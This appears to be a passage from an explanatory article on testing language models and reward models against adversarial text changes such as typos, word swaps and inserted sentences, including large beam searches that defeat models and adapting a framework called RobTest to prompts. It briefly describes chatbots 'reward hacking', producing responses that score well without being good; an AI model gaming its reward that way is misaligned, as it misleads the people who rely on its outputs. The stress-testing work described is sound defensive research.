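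This definition avoids most problems with validity, because a passage about tea remains irrelevant however many letters someone changes. A long series of word swaps could still improve a rejected response, so a tester should read some of the successful attacks. When Tamber and colleagues insert unrelated sentences into good texts, they use a stricter rule and count any rise in score as a failure of the model, even a tiny one that leaves the order unchanged. A tester who cares only about search results would count changes of order instead.

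The model's scores can guide the attack, as in TextFooler. Tamber and colleagues use a search that keeps the 16 best versions of a text at each step and generates 16 new candidates from each, for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates per text. Smaller searches made models look more robust than they were. They also record how many steps each attack needed, which can still distinguish between models when a strong attack eventually defeats all of them.

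Models trained to resist one kind of attack often remained vulnerable to others. The proposed remedy is to train models on a combination of letter-level edits, word swaps, inserted text and small changes to the numbers that represent the words. For most of these, the training penalises the model whenever an altered text scores higher than the original. The combination made models more robust and better at their ordinary tasks. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward models learned less "reward hacking" (producing responses that score well without being good).

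### Adapting RobTest to prompts

RobTest's dimensions apply to prompts with little change. A tester can add typing errors, synonyms or distractions to the instruction and to the user's text, and report separate scores for the two, because a company can correct its own instruction but can't control what customers type. The perturbation degree also remains useful, since Yang and colleagues found that models change their answers more often as more of the text changes.

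The control for randomness is enough for the average-case score but not for the worst-case score. A model that gives a wrong answer on 1% of runs by chance would fail at least one of 100 altered versions of most texts, even if the alterations had no effect. The tester should therefore also run the original prompt 100 times on each text and compare the share of texts with no failures in the two sets of runs.

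Word importance is the hardest part to replace. If a service hides its confidence scores, a tester could estimate them by repeating each prompt and counting the answers. But if a model gives the right label 90% of the time, ten runs will often produce eight to ten correct answers, so a fall to 85% would go unnoticed. Detecting it would take hundreds of runs for every word. Random changes are more practical for the user's text and also avoid the distortions that overconfident models cause.

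A word's importance is easier to measure in the instruction than in the input. The tester can remove the word, run the shortened instruction on several hundred texts and see how far accuracy falls, which requires only the model's answers. However, this takes many queries. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 passes through a dataset to attack one instruction.

RobTest's definition of validity assumes that each input has a label. Romanou and colleagues replace it with a broader rule, under which a change is valid if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged that only five of 2,400 altered questions broke this rule. In some of the five, the generator had deleted a small word such as "of", which made the relation between two quantities unclear.

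Tasks such as summarising have no single expected answer, so the tester must check the altered input and the output separately. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) tests generated text by altering source articles with synonyms, paraphrases, or swapped letters and deleted words. If a deletion removes the date of an event, a summary without the date is correct. Judges should therefore compare each summary with the altered article as well as with the summary of the original.
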